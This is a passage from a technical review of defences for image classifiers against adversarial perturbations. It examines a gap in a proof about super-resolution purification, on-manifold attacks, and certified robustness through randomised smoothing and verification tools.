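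The assumption about the weights is too favourable to the defence, however, because a classifier has to respond to differences between photographs, and those differences lie along K. If the weights lay entirely in tangent directions, the projection would give no protection. A trained classifier falls somewhere between these two cases, and no projection can remove the sensitivity it needs to tell photographs apart.

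### How many dimensions photographs have

The figure of 40 comes from the range that Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated for ImageNet. Their method uses the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours in the data set. In a space of dimension k, the number of points within a radius T grows like T to the power k, so in high dimensions the nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the distances to an image's nearest neighbours, the estimate from m neighbours is

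(m − 1) / (ln(T_m/T₁) + ln(T_m/T₂) + … + ln(T_m/T_{m−1})).

For neighbours at distances of 90, 95 and 100, this gives 2/(0.105 + 0.051), or about 13. The estimate for a whole data set combines the results for many images.

| Data set | 3 neighbours | 5 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
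| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Pope and colleagues checked the method on pictures of dogs made by an image generator, varying only 10 of the generator's 128 input numbers. The dimension could then be at most 10, and the estimates settled around 10. They warn that nobody can be sure real photographs lie near a manifold or meet the method's assumptions, such as an even density of images in small neighbourhoods.

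The estimate of K's dimension applies at the typical distance between neighbouring photographs in the collection, which is probably much greater than the length of an adversarial perturbation. At a finer scale, photographs also differ in grain, sensor noise and the exact arrangement of leaves or fur, so K may have many more dimensions. If it had 10,000, the projection would leave about 1.6 of the 6.09 units of random noise instead of 0.10. The flat example is therefore probably too favourable to the defender.

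The curvature of K adds another error. If two points of K are a distance s apart, the vector between them can have a component normal to K of up to s²/(2r), where r is the reach of K, as *Fitting a manifold to data in the presence of large noise* (2023) derives from Federer's work. For s = 6.09, this bound is about 0.2 if r = 100 and about 1.1 if r = 17. Treating K as flat may therefore introduce an error larger than the perturbations that fool a classifier at ordinary attack budgets.

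### The published proof

Write F(x) = A·M(x) for the first two steps of PuriFlow, where M is the super-resolution network and A is the linear operation that shrinks its output. Proposition 1 of Park and colleagues states that if M is ideal and smooth, F carries a slightly altered image close to its projection onto the tangent space at the original. The proof, in their supplement, goes as follows, with the notation changed to match the definitions above:

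1. Since F is smooth, a Taylor expansion around the clean image gives F(x + ρ) = F(x) + Jρ + terms of order ‖ρ‖². Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output value changes with each input value.
2. An ideal super-resolution network returns a large image that shrinks back to its input, so F(x) ≈ x.
3. Close to x, the manifold K is nearly flat, so its tangent space describes it well.
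4. Therefore J ≈ P.
5. Substituting steps 2 and 4 into step 1 gives F(x + ρ) ≈ x + Pρ, with an error of at most C‖ρ‖² for some constant C.
6. This error tends to zero as the perturbation gets smaller.

A defence that did nothing would also satisfy step 6, because the distance between the untouched image x + ρ and its projection x + Pρ is at most ‖ρ‖, which also tends to zero. The more important result is therefore the rate in step 5, where the error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's length. This helps only if C is small. For a perturbation of length 6.09, the square is about 37, so C would have to be below about 0.16 for the bound to improve on leaving the image alone. Park and colleagues do not estimate C.

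A second version of the proof replaces C with half the greatest curvature of K. To do this, Park and colleagues replace the second derivatives of F, which come from the network, with the curvature of the manifold. They do not justify this step, and it needs justification because a network can have large second derivatives even where K is flat.

### The gap in the proof

The main difficulty is step 4. The objection here is an inference from the published equations and does not come from another study.

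Step 2 says that F leaves natural images alone. Consider a path of natural images through x that sets off in the tangent direction v. Since F returns every image on the path unchanged, differentiating along it gives

Jv = v for every tangent direction v.

Step 4 requires this, but it also requires that Jw = 0 for every normal direction w, so that F removes changes leading away from K. Steps 1 to 3 don't imply this second condition, because step 2 describes F only on K, and moving in a normal direction leaves K immediately. Park and colleagues justify step 4 by saying that J acts along the tangent directions while barely distorting the manifold, which doesn't address the normal directions. These make up nearly all of the space, since only 40 of its 150,528 dimensions are tangent.

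Imagine pictures with only two pixel values, (a, b), and suppose the natural ones are those with b = 0. Each of these maps leaves every natural picture exactly as it is:

- (a, b) → (a, 0) deletes the unnatural part, as the proposition claims.
- (a, b) → (a, b) does nothing.
- (a, b) → (a, 5b) makes the unnatural part five times as large.
- (a, b) → (a + 5b, 0) always returns a natural picture, but turns an unnatural change into a natural one five times the size.

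All four meet the condition in step 2, but J equals P only for the first. The last is the most troublesome for the theory behind the defence. It is idempotent and always outputs a natural image, yet its output for an attacked picture can lie 5‖ρ‖ from the original, well beyond the 2‖ρ‖ bound. So besides producing natural images and leaving natural images unchanged, the defence has to return the *nearest* natural image, or at least a near one.

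If we also assumed that the output of F always lies in K and that J is symmetric, J would have to equal P. Park and colleagues attribute these properties to the diffusion model's denoising step, writing J² = J = Jᵀ, but do not state them for super-resolution. They also warn that the diffusion model may be inaccurate on altered images because it was trained only on clean and noisy ones. The same caution applies to super-resolution networks.

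### Networks whose output shrinks back to the input

For step 2, the proof cites Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues (2016), in *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution*. Their work supports a conclusion opposite to the proposition's. They require the enlarged image to shrink back to the input for every input x, a property called consistency, and they build it into the network with a final layer:

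g(x) = f(x) − A⁺A·f(x) + A⁺x.

Here f is any super-resolution network, and A⁺ is a fixed enlargement chosen so that shrinking immediately afterwards returns the input. The layer replaces the part of the network's output that shrinking would preserve with the enlarged input. Shrinking the result therefore gives A·f(x) − A·f(x) + x = x for any f and any x, whether or not x looks natural.

Putting an attacked image through such a network and then shrinking it gives F(x + ρ) = x + ρ, so the perturbation is unchanged and the Jacobian is the identity matrix, not P. The projection in Sønderby and colleagues' layer is onto the set of large images that shrink to the given input. If the input carries a perturbation, every image in that set carries it too.

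The proof therefore has a problem whether super-resolution is consistent only on natural images or on all images. In the first case the Jacobian is unconstrained in normal directions, and in the second the defence does nothing.

Real networks depart from consistency by very different amounts. *SRFlow* (2020) compares several networks that enlarged clean DIV2K photographs by a factor of 4. When the results were shrunk and compared with the inputs, the peak signal-to-noise ratios were 54.89 decibels for EDSR, 49.20 for RRDB and 39.03 for ESRGAN, equivalent to typical errors of about 0.5, 0.9 and 2.9 steps out of 255. RRDB was trained on pixel errors, and ESRGAN adds perceptual training to the same basic design. EDSR thus reproduces its clean input almost to within rounding, while ESRGAN's errors are nearly as large as a perturbation of 4 steps. Sønderby and colleagues saw the same pattern on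 faces. Without their layer, the average squared mismatch was 0.00008 for a network trained on pixel errors and 0.0023 for one with adversarial training.

The network that Park and colleagues call ESRGAN is probably even less consistent. They took its weights from Real-ESRGAN, whose training inputs include artificial blur, noise and compression. A network that has learned to remove noise is inconsistent by design, which would help to explain why enlarging and shrinking images restored some accuracy in their tests.

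An easy experiment could test this. EDSR, followed by the same kind of downscaling used in its training, should give little protection against a gray-box attack, while a network trained to remove noise should give more. Park and colleagues tested EDSR only as a first step before a long diffusion process, where the choice of first step hardly mattered.

### When the classifier sees the larger image

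Proposition 1 does not cover the 2019 defence, which never shrinks the enlarged image. Mustafa and colleagues say their network maps images from a low-resolution manifold to a high-resolution one. For Inception v3 the input has 268,203 values and the output has 1,072,812, so the map is not a projection in the strict sense. Idempotence is undefined for this map, because a second pass would enlarge the image again.

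Consistency still limits what such a network can remove. Suppose shrinking means averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, and the network is consistent on both the clean and the attacked image. The difference between the two enlarged images, M(x + ρ) − M(x), must then average down to exactly ρ. Four numbers with an average of m have squares that add up to at least 4m². Adding this up over all the blocks gives

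‖M(x + ρ) − M(x)‖ ≥ 2‖ρ‖.

A consistent network therefore at least doubles the perturbation's Euclidean length, as copying each pixel four times does. The enlarged image has four times as many values, so the perturbation is at least as strong per pixel as before. If such a defence restores the right label, it must present the perturbation at a size or in a pattern that the classifier does not respond to. This agrees with the interpolation tests, in which plain doubling gave most of the gain.

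The network can still choose how the four values in each block vary around their average, which might break up the attacker's pattern more than plain copying does. The network may also be less consistent on attacked images than on clean ones, which are the only images the published measurements cover. Either could explain why the network's gain is larger than interpolation's.

### Natural-looking output can make a network less stable

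Training a network to produce more natural images may make things worse. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, proved a limit on any restoration method that always gives the same output for the same input. Let W measure how far the method's pairs of inputs and outputs are, statistically, from real pairs of degraded and original images. If the degradation destroys information, then for all methods with W below any chosen level there are positive constants m₁ and m₂ such that

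greatest amplification ≥ m₁/√W − m₂.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. It grows without limit as W approaches zero.

This happens because many different large images shrink to nearly the same small one. A method whose outputs match real photographs statistically has to produce all of this variety, but it can give only one output per input, so it must switch between very different outputs as the input changes slightly. The fourth map in the two-pixel example, which always returns a natural picture but may return a distant one, has the same fault.

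Ohayon and colleagues confirmed the pattern on more than a dozen ×4 super-resolution networks, though their main plots omit some that were far from the trade-off. They also attacked a complete system in which GFPGAN, which produces realistic faces, enlarged 1,000 noisy 32-pixel faces by a factor of 16 and a classifier labelled the results by gender. Small changes to the inputs, designed to produce faces labelled "female", raised the share with that label from 63.3% to 72.2%, and the altered outputs gained features such as make-up and jewellery. With an RRDB network trained only on pixel errors, which gives blurrier faces, the share fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

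These attacked outputs still looked like natural faces, so a detector of unnatural images would have had little to detect. Enlarging an image by a factor of 2 requires inventing much less detail than enlarging it by a factor of 16, so the effect on the 2019 defence is probably milder. The theorem does not give numerical values for the constants, so it does not show how large the effect would be.

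### Adversarial images that survive an exact projection

Even a perfect projection leaves an image already in K unchanged. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) bases an attack on this. The paper represents the manifold with a generator G, so that K is the set of all images G(z). It considers a defence that rejects inputs at distance η or more from K and replaces every other input with the closest image in K.

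Suppose two inputs are at most ε apart and the defence accepts both. Each moves by less than η, so the two projected images are less than 2η + ε apart. Jalal and colleagues therefore search directly for a pair z and z′ that makes

the difference between C(G(z)) and C(G(z′)) as large as possible, while ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε.

The defence is safe if no such pair changes the label, even when its search for the closest image is inaccurate. If a pair does change the label, the fault is in the classifier, and a better projection would not help. This attack reduced the accuracy of the simple defence to 0%.

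Athalye and colleagues had reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy only to 55%, using BPDA. They had also found adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs, but these did not fool the real defence, because its search for the closest image is inexact. Jalal and colleagues solved this problem with a modified version of the attack. They looked for digits that stayed adversarial on average when they added random noise of a fixed length, which imitates the search's errors. Accuracy fell to 3% with the same budget and settings, so Defense-GAN's remaining robustness had been almost entirely due to the weaker attack.

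As a remedy, Jalal and colleagues propose training the classifier on such pairs, so that it gives similar answers to nearby images on the manifold. This turns the sufficient condition from earlier in the section into a training objective. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, the method raised white-box accuracy on MNIST from 91.88%, the previous best, to 96.26% for perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 1.5. It needs a generator that covers the data well, which is much easier to achieve for digits than for ImageNet. If the generator is poor, η has to be large, and the training then protects against pairs of images that no attacker could use.

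### Classes that a continuous network cannot keep apart

Jang and colleagues proved that a generator may be unable to reproduce the gaps between classes when each class has its own manifold. Real data include some noise, so they consider the region where the probability density exceeds a threshold. If the gaps are wide enough compared with the noise, there is a threshold for which this region contains all the manifolds and splits into separate pieces, each with at most one class.

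A generator is a continuous function, so it cannot split a connected region into separate pieces. Jang and colleagues show that if the generator's random inputs come from fewer clusters (Gaussian distributions, in their theorem) than the data have pieces, its outputs cannot form the right number of pieces. The density of generated images must then be above the threshold in some places where the density of real images is below it.

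The effect was measured on three artificial two-dimensional data sets: a pair of crescents, three spirals and two concentric circles. Points were moved 0.2 off their manifold, and a generator projected them back. An ideal projection would return each point to where it started. With too few input clusters, the average errors were 0.647, 1.523 and 0.699. Using one cluster per class and training each cluster on its own class reduced them to 0.148, 0.443 and 0.180. If the errors are on the same scale as the 0.2 shift, an exact projection could be off by at most 0.4, a bound that the learned projection exceeded on all three data sets when it had too few clusters.

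A super-resolution network takes an image as input instead of random numbers, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but a similar argument does. The set of all possible input images is connected and the network is continuous, so its outputs also form a connected set. If K consists of separate pieces, the network cannot send every input into K and also leave every natural image unchanged. For example, if a photograph of a cat and one of a dog lie in different pieces and the network leaves both unchanged, some input on the straight line between them must produce an output outside K.

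This matters only if the attacker can move an image that far. *Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning* (2022) notes that the nearest-point projection onto K is continuous at points whose distance from K is less than K's reach. In principle, a network could therefore match the projection exactly for small perturbations and make its unavoidable mistakes on larger ones. For perturbations of a few steps per pixel, the on-manifold attack is probably the more serious limit. It is also unclear whether natural images form separate pieces, since a photograph can show a cat and a dog together, or an animal too blurred to identify.

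### What to measure on a real network

A researcher can test directly whether a network behaves like a projection. For a 224 by 224 image the Jacobian of F has about 23 billion entries, but nobody needs to compute all of them. Passing two slightly different images through the network and subtracting the outputs gives the effect of J on any chosen direction, and standard software gives it exactly. No study seems to have reported this full set of measurements for the 2019 network or for PuriFlow:

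- Gain across the manifold: ‖F(x + ρ) − F(x)‖/‖ρ‖ for random noise, which lies almost entirely in normal directions. An exact projection in the flat example gives about 0.016, while a consistent network gives 1. The same ratio for gray-box adversarial perturbations shows how much of an actual attack survives.
- Gain along the manifold: the same ratio for small natural changes, such as a slight shift, rotation or brightening. It should be close to 1, and the output should change in the same direction as the input. A much lower value means that the network erases real differences between photographs.
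- Leakage: the part of the response to random noise that lies along those natural changes. A large value would mean that the network turns unnatural perturbations into natural ones, as in the fourth two-pixel map.
- Worst-case gain: the largest ratio that an attack on the network can find. Ohayon and colleagues used changes of one step per pixel for this. If the output is larger than the input, root-mean-square values are better than total lengths, because merely copying pixels increases the total length.
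- Rate: the change in the output when the noise is half as strong. If Proposition 1 is right, any response well above the tiny tangent part comes from the squared term, and should fall to about a quarter. If it falls only by half, J is not close to P.
- Effect on the classifier: the change in the classifier's loss that the surviving perturbation causes, compared with random noise of the same length. A short remainder that still lines up with the classifier's gradient can do more harm than a long one that does not.

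## Certifying robustness with random noise and Lipschitz bounds

A defence that survives one attack may still fail against a better one. A certificate is a proof that no change to a given image can alter the prediction if the change is shorter than some distance, called the certified radius. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. It is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack of that size, whereas accuracy measured under white-box attacks is an upper bound.

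### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing builds a certifiable classifier out of any existing one. It makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let p be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning label stays the same for every change of ℓ2 length less than

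R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With pixel values between 0 and 1, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too, and the old and new clouds overlap. Among all classifiers that give the label to a share p of the old cloud, the worst has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share of the new cloud is

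Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.5 cuts the worst-case share of votes from 90% to 61%, and a change of length 0.64 cuts it to 50%, where the label can flip. Every other classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as many votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

Nobody can compute the true probability for a neural network, so p is estimated from a sample. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the label, a lower bound with 99.9% confidence is about 0.89, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.61. The sample size also limits the radius, because even if all 10,000 copies get the label, the lower bound is only 0.9993 and R cannot exceed about 3.2σ.

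Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies. They could predict a label without a certificate in 0.15 seconds using 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can force more abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie, even with a perturbation inside the certified radius.

### What a radius allows per pixel

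Most of the attacks in earlier sections had a per-pixel budget, while this certificate limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing all n pixel values by ε gives a change of length ε√n, so a radius R covers every attack with a per-pixel budget below R/√n. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so √n is about 388, and a radius of 1.0 covers a budget of only about 0.0026, or 0.66/255. Covering the common budget of 4/255 would take a radius of 6.09, and 8/255 would take 12.2.

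The certificate is more useful against concentrated changes. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. The certificate also covers some real attacks that spread over the whole picture, such as the minimal-change attack described earlier, whose changes had an average length of 0.28.

### Putting a denoiser before the classifier

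An ordinary classifier copes badly with this much noise, since σ = 0.25 is already about 64 steps out of 255. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced that denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model:

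1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Multiply the result by √a, to match the mixture of image and noise that the diffusion model expects.
3. Let the model estimate the clean image in a single step.
4. Classify the estimate.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and count the votes.

The right value of a satisfies (1 − a)/a = σ², where σ is the noise level on the model's pixel scale. That scale runs from −1 to 1, twice the width of the usual 0 to 1 scale, so noise of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes σ = 1.0, which gives a = 0.5. Radii computed on the model's scale need to be halved before they can be compared with results on the usual scale.

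The proof requires no assumptions about the denoiser, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for "any deterministic or random function", which includes a denoiser followed by a classifier. A bad denoiser lowers p, and therefore the radius, but cannot make the certificate false. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) makes the same point. This is an advantage over Proposition 1 in the previous section, which assumes an ideal super-resolution network.

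The same theorem could certify the 2019 super-resolution defence if a defender first added random noise to copies of the image and then took a vote over their labels. However, the certificates would probably be small or absent. The defence's wavelet denoiser is set for noise of about 10 steps, and EDSR was trained on clean images, so many of the noisy copies would get wrong labels.

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33% for *Denoised Smoothing*, 49% for Cohen and colleagues and 57% for the best earlier method. Some of the gain probably comes from their classifier, a transformer with 305 million parameters that labels 88.6% of clean images correctly, whereas Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50.

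Carlini and colleagues also found that a single denoising step usually helped the classifier more than the full diffusion process. Although the full process produces sharper images, it invents details, which sometimes belong to a different object. Images from a single step are blurrier but more faithful to the original.

### Certified accuracy with super-resolution

Park and colleagues added super-resolution to this method and kept the same type of classifier. For each radius, the table gives the best certified accuracy across noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

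| ℓ2 radius | Per-pixel budget covered | Denoised smoothing | With super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 71.1 | 72.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 38.1 | 45.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 29.5 | 33.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 13.1 | 21.3 |

The gain of one point at radius 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Each study certified 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the two studies may have used different images. The gains at radii 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 are larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

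At radius 3.0, though, the result depends heavily on the number of noisy copies. With σ = 1.0 and 10,000 copies, the number Carlini and colleagues used, an image can be certified only if at most about 3 copies get a different label. With 100,000 copies, about 100 may differ, roughly three times the rate. Park and colleagues do not state how many copies they used, so a larger sample could account for some of the eight-point gain.

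Super-resolution slightly lowers accuracy at radius zero when the noise is weak, from 82.8% to 80.5% at σ = 0.25, but raises it from 60.0% to 63.6% when the noise is strong.

### Whether the noise comes before or after super-resolution

A certificate covers changes to the image that the noise is added to. Park and colleagues give two descriptions of their certified system that differ on which image this is, and the meaning of their results depends on which description is right.

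The text of the supplement defines the smoothed classifier by adding noise to the input x, and describes an off-the-shelf model that purifies the noisy image. If super-resolution is part of that model, the noise is added before super-resolution and the theorem applies to the whole system. The radii in the table then cover changes to the input, and super-resolution improves certified robustness.

**Noise second.** The algorithm they cite for the same experiment enlarges and shrinks the image, then adds noise, then denoises and classifies. The overview of PuriFlow in Park and colleagues' main paper has the same order. The theorem then applies only to the steps after super-resolution. It proves that the label survives changes of length R to the super-resolved image F(x), but an attacker changes x. If F can stretch a change by a factor of up to L, the proof covers input changes only up to

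R/L.

Park and colleagues more likely added the noise after super-resolution than before it. The diffusion model is designed to remove Gaussian noise at a known level, and a super-resolution network applied to a noisy image would alter that noise. Denoisers can be very sensitive to such a mismatch. When Carlini and colleagues tested a denoiser trained only at a noise level of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 79.0% at that level and 16.2% at 0.5. If Park and colleagues had instead run their complete algorithm on images that were already noisy, each image would have received noise twice, and it would be odd for accuracy at σ = 1.0 to exceed that of denoised smoothing. The code used to produce the table would show which order they used.

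The order also affects the comparison between the two methods. Suppose the first stage only doubled the contrast, so that F(x) = 2x. Noise of 0.5 added afterwards would do as much damage as noise of 0.25 added to the original picture. More copies would get the right label, and the radius around F(x) would often look larger. But F would also double the length of every change to the input, so the true radius would be half the apparent one, which is exactly what denoised smoothing gives with noise of 0.25. Super-resolution sharpens edges, which raises contrast locally, so some of the gain in the table could come from this effect when noise is added second.

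L is unlikely to be below 1, because a network that leaves natural images unchanged has a gain of 1 along the manifold, as the previous section explained. The published radii are therefore the best case when noise is added after F, and they hold only if F never enlarges a change. Attacks on super-resolution networks have found changes that the networks enlarge many times over, although those tests did not shrink the output again.

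A defender could avoid the problem by adding noise to the input, denoising it in one step, applying super-resolution to the estimate and then classifying the result. The theorem would cover the input whatever the super-resolution network did. Single-step estimates are blurry, so restoring sharp detail might help the classifier, but the network might also sharpen details that the denoiser got wrong. Neither study reports results for this order.

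### Multiplying the gains of the stages

A defender who does not want to add noise can try to bound how far the system's outputs can move. Suppose the classifier's score for the right class exceeds every other score by at least m, its margin. Suppose also that the super-resolution network lengthens any change by a factor of at most L_M, and that a change of length 1 in the enlarged image can move any gap between two scores by at most L_C. Then no input change shorter than

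m/(L_C · L_M)

can alter the label. With m = 6, L_C = 10 and L_M = 2, the certified radius is 6/20 = 0.3. If the network could lengthen changes twentyfold, the radius would fall to 0.03. The two gains are Lipschitz constants, and they need to hold only for images within the radius being certified.

Randomised smoothing is a special case. Cohen and colleagues note that the score Φ⁻¹(s), where s is the share of votes for a class, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the image. Dividing the margin, Φ⁻¹(p), by 1/σ gives the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Adding a stage with gain L in front multiplies the divisor by L, so the corrected radius is R/L.

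The Lipschitz bound for the 2019 defence needs an extra factor for its wavelet denoiser. Soft thresholding with a fixed threshold never amplifies a change in its input, but BayesShrink, which adapts its threshold to the coefficients, can. Doubling the coefficients in the earlier quiet sub-band changes the input by 0.091 and the output by 0.142, so the denoiser's maximum gain is at least about 1.6.

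A certificate needs a proven upper limit on the gain, but an attack can only show that the gain is at least some value. The simplest way to get an upper limit is to multiply the limits for all the layers, but the result is usually far too large. If each convolution in EDSR could at most double the length of a change, the limit for one residual block, with its scaling factor of 0.1, would be 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 1.4. For all 32 blocks it would be 1.4³², or about 47,000, and the radius in the example would shrink to about 0.00001. The true gain is probably far lower, because no single change is likely to be the worst case for every layer. Cohen and colleagues say that such bounds are very loose for expressive networks and that exact local Lipschitz constants are intractable to compute.

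A much smaller network, such as SESR-M2, should be easier to bound.

### What verification tools can handle

Verification tools get tighter bounds by analysing one image at a time. They calculate, layer by layer, limits on the values the network could produce from any allowed input. If the final limits guarantee that the right class scores highest, the tool has proved the label safe. If they are too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

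*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks on which the leading verification tools competed in July 2026. The one closest to a super-resolution defence has a similar two-stage structure, with an image generator followed by a second network that examines the picture. However, its pictures are only 32 or 64 pixels wide and only five input numbers vary, whereas an attacker can change 150,528 numbers in a 224-pixel photograph.

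Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and includes problems in which all 150,528 input values may change, though tools may not be able to solve the hardest of these. The benchmark for vision transformers uses networks cut to two or three layers, CIFAR-10 pictures and changes of only 1/255.

Networks that output whole images are even harder to verify, because a tool has to bound every output pixel. The nearest well-studied case is segmentation, where a network labels each pixel of an image. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) state in *NNV3*, a paper on a verification tool for many kinds of network, that exact verification cannot handle high-dimensional segmentation. They list autoencoders, which also turn images into images, as future work.

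For such cases NNV3 offers a probabilistic method, which Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) developed further in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. The method runs the network on thousands of randomly perturbed images, builds a region around some of the outputs, and uses the other outputs to work out how much to enlarge the region. Hashemi and colleagues applied it to a network with 14.8 million parameters that segments X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels, and the analysis took 5.6 minutes on average. With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random perturbations give an output inside the region.

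This method should work on a super-resolution network of similar size, but it would not certify the network against attack. The guarantee applies to random perturbations, and adversarial perturbations, which do far more harm, are extremely rare among them. Randomised smoothing also uses random samples, but only to estimate p, and its theorem then covers every perturbation within the radius.
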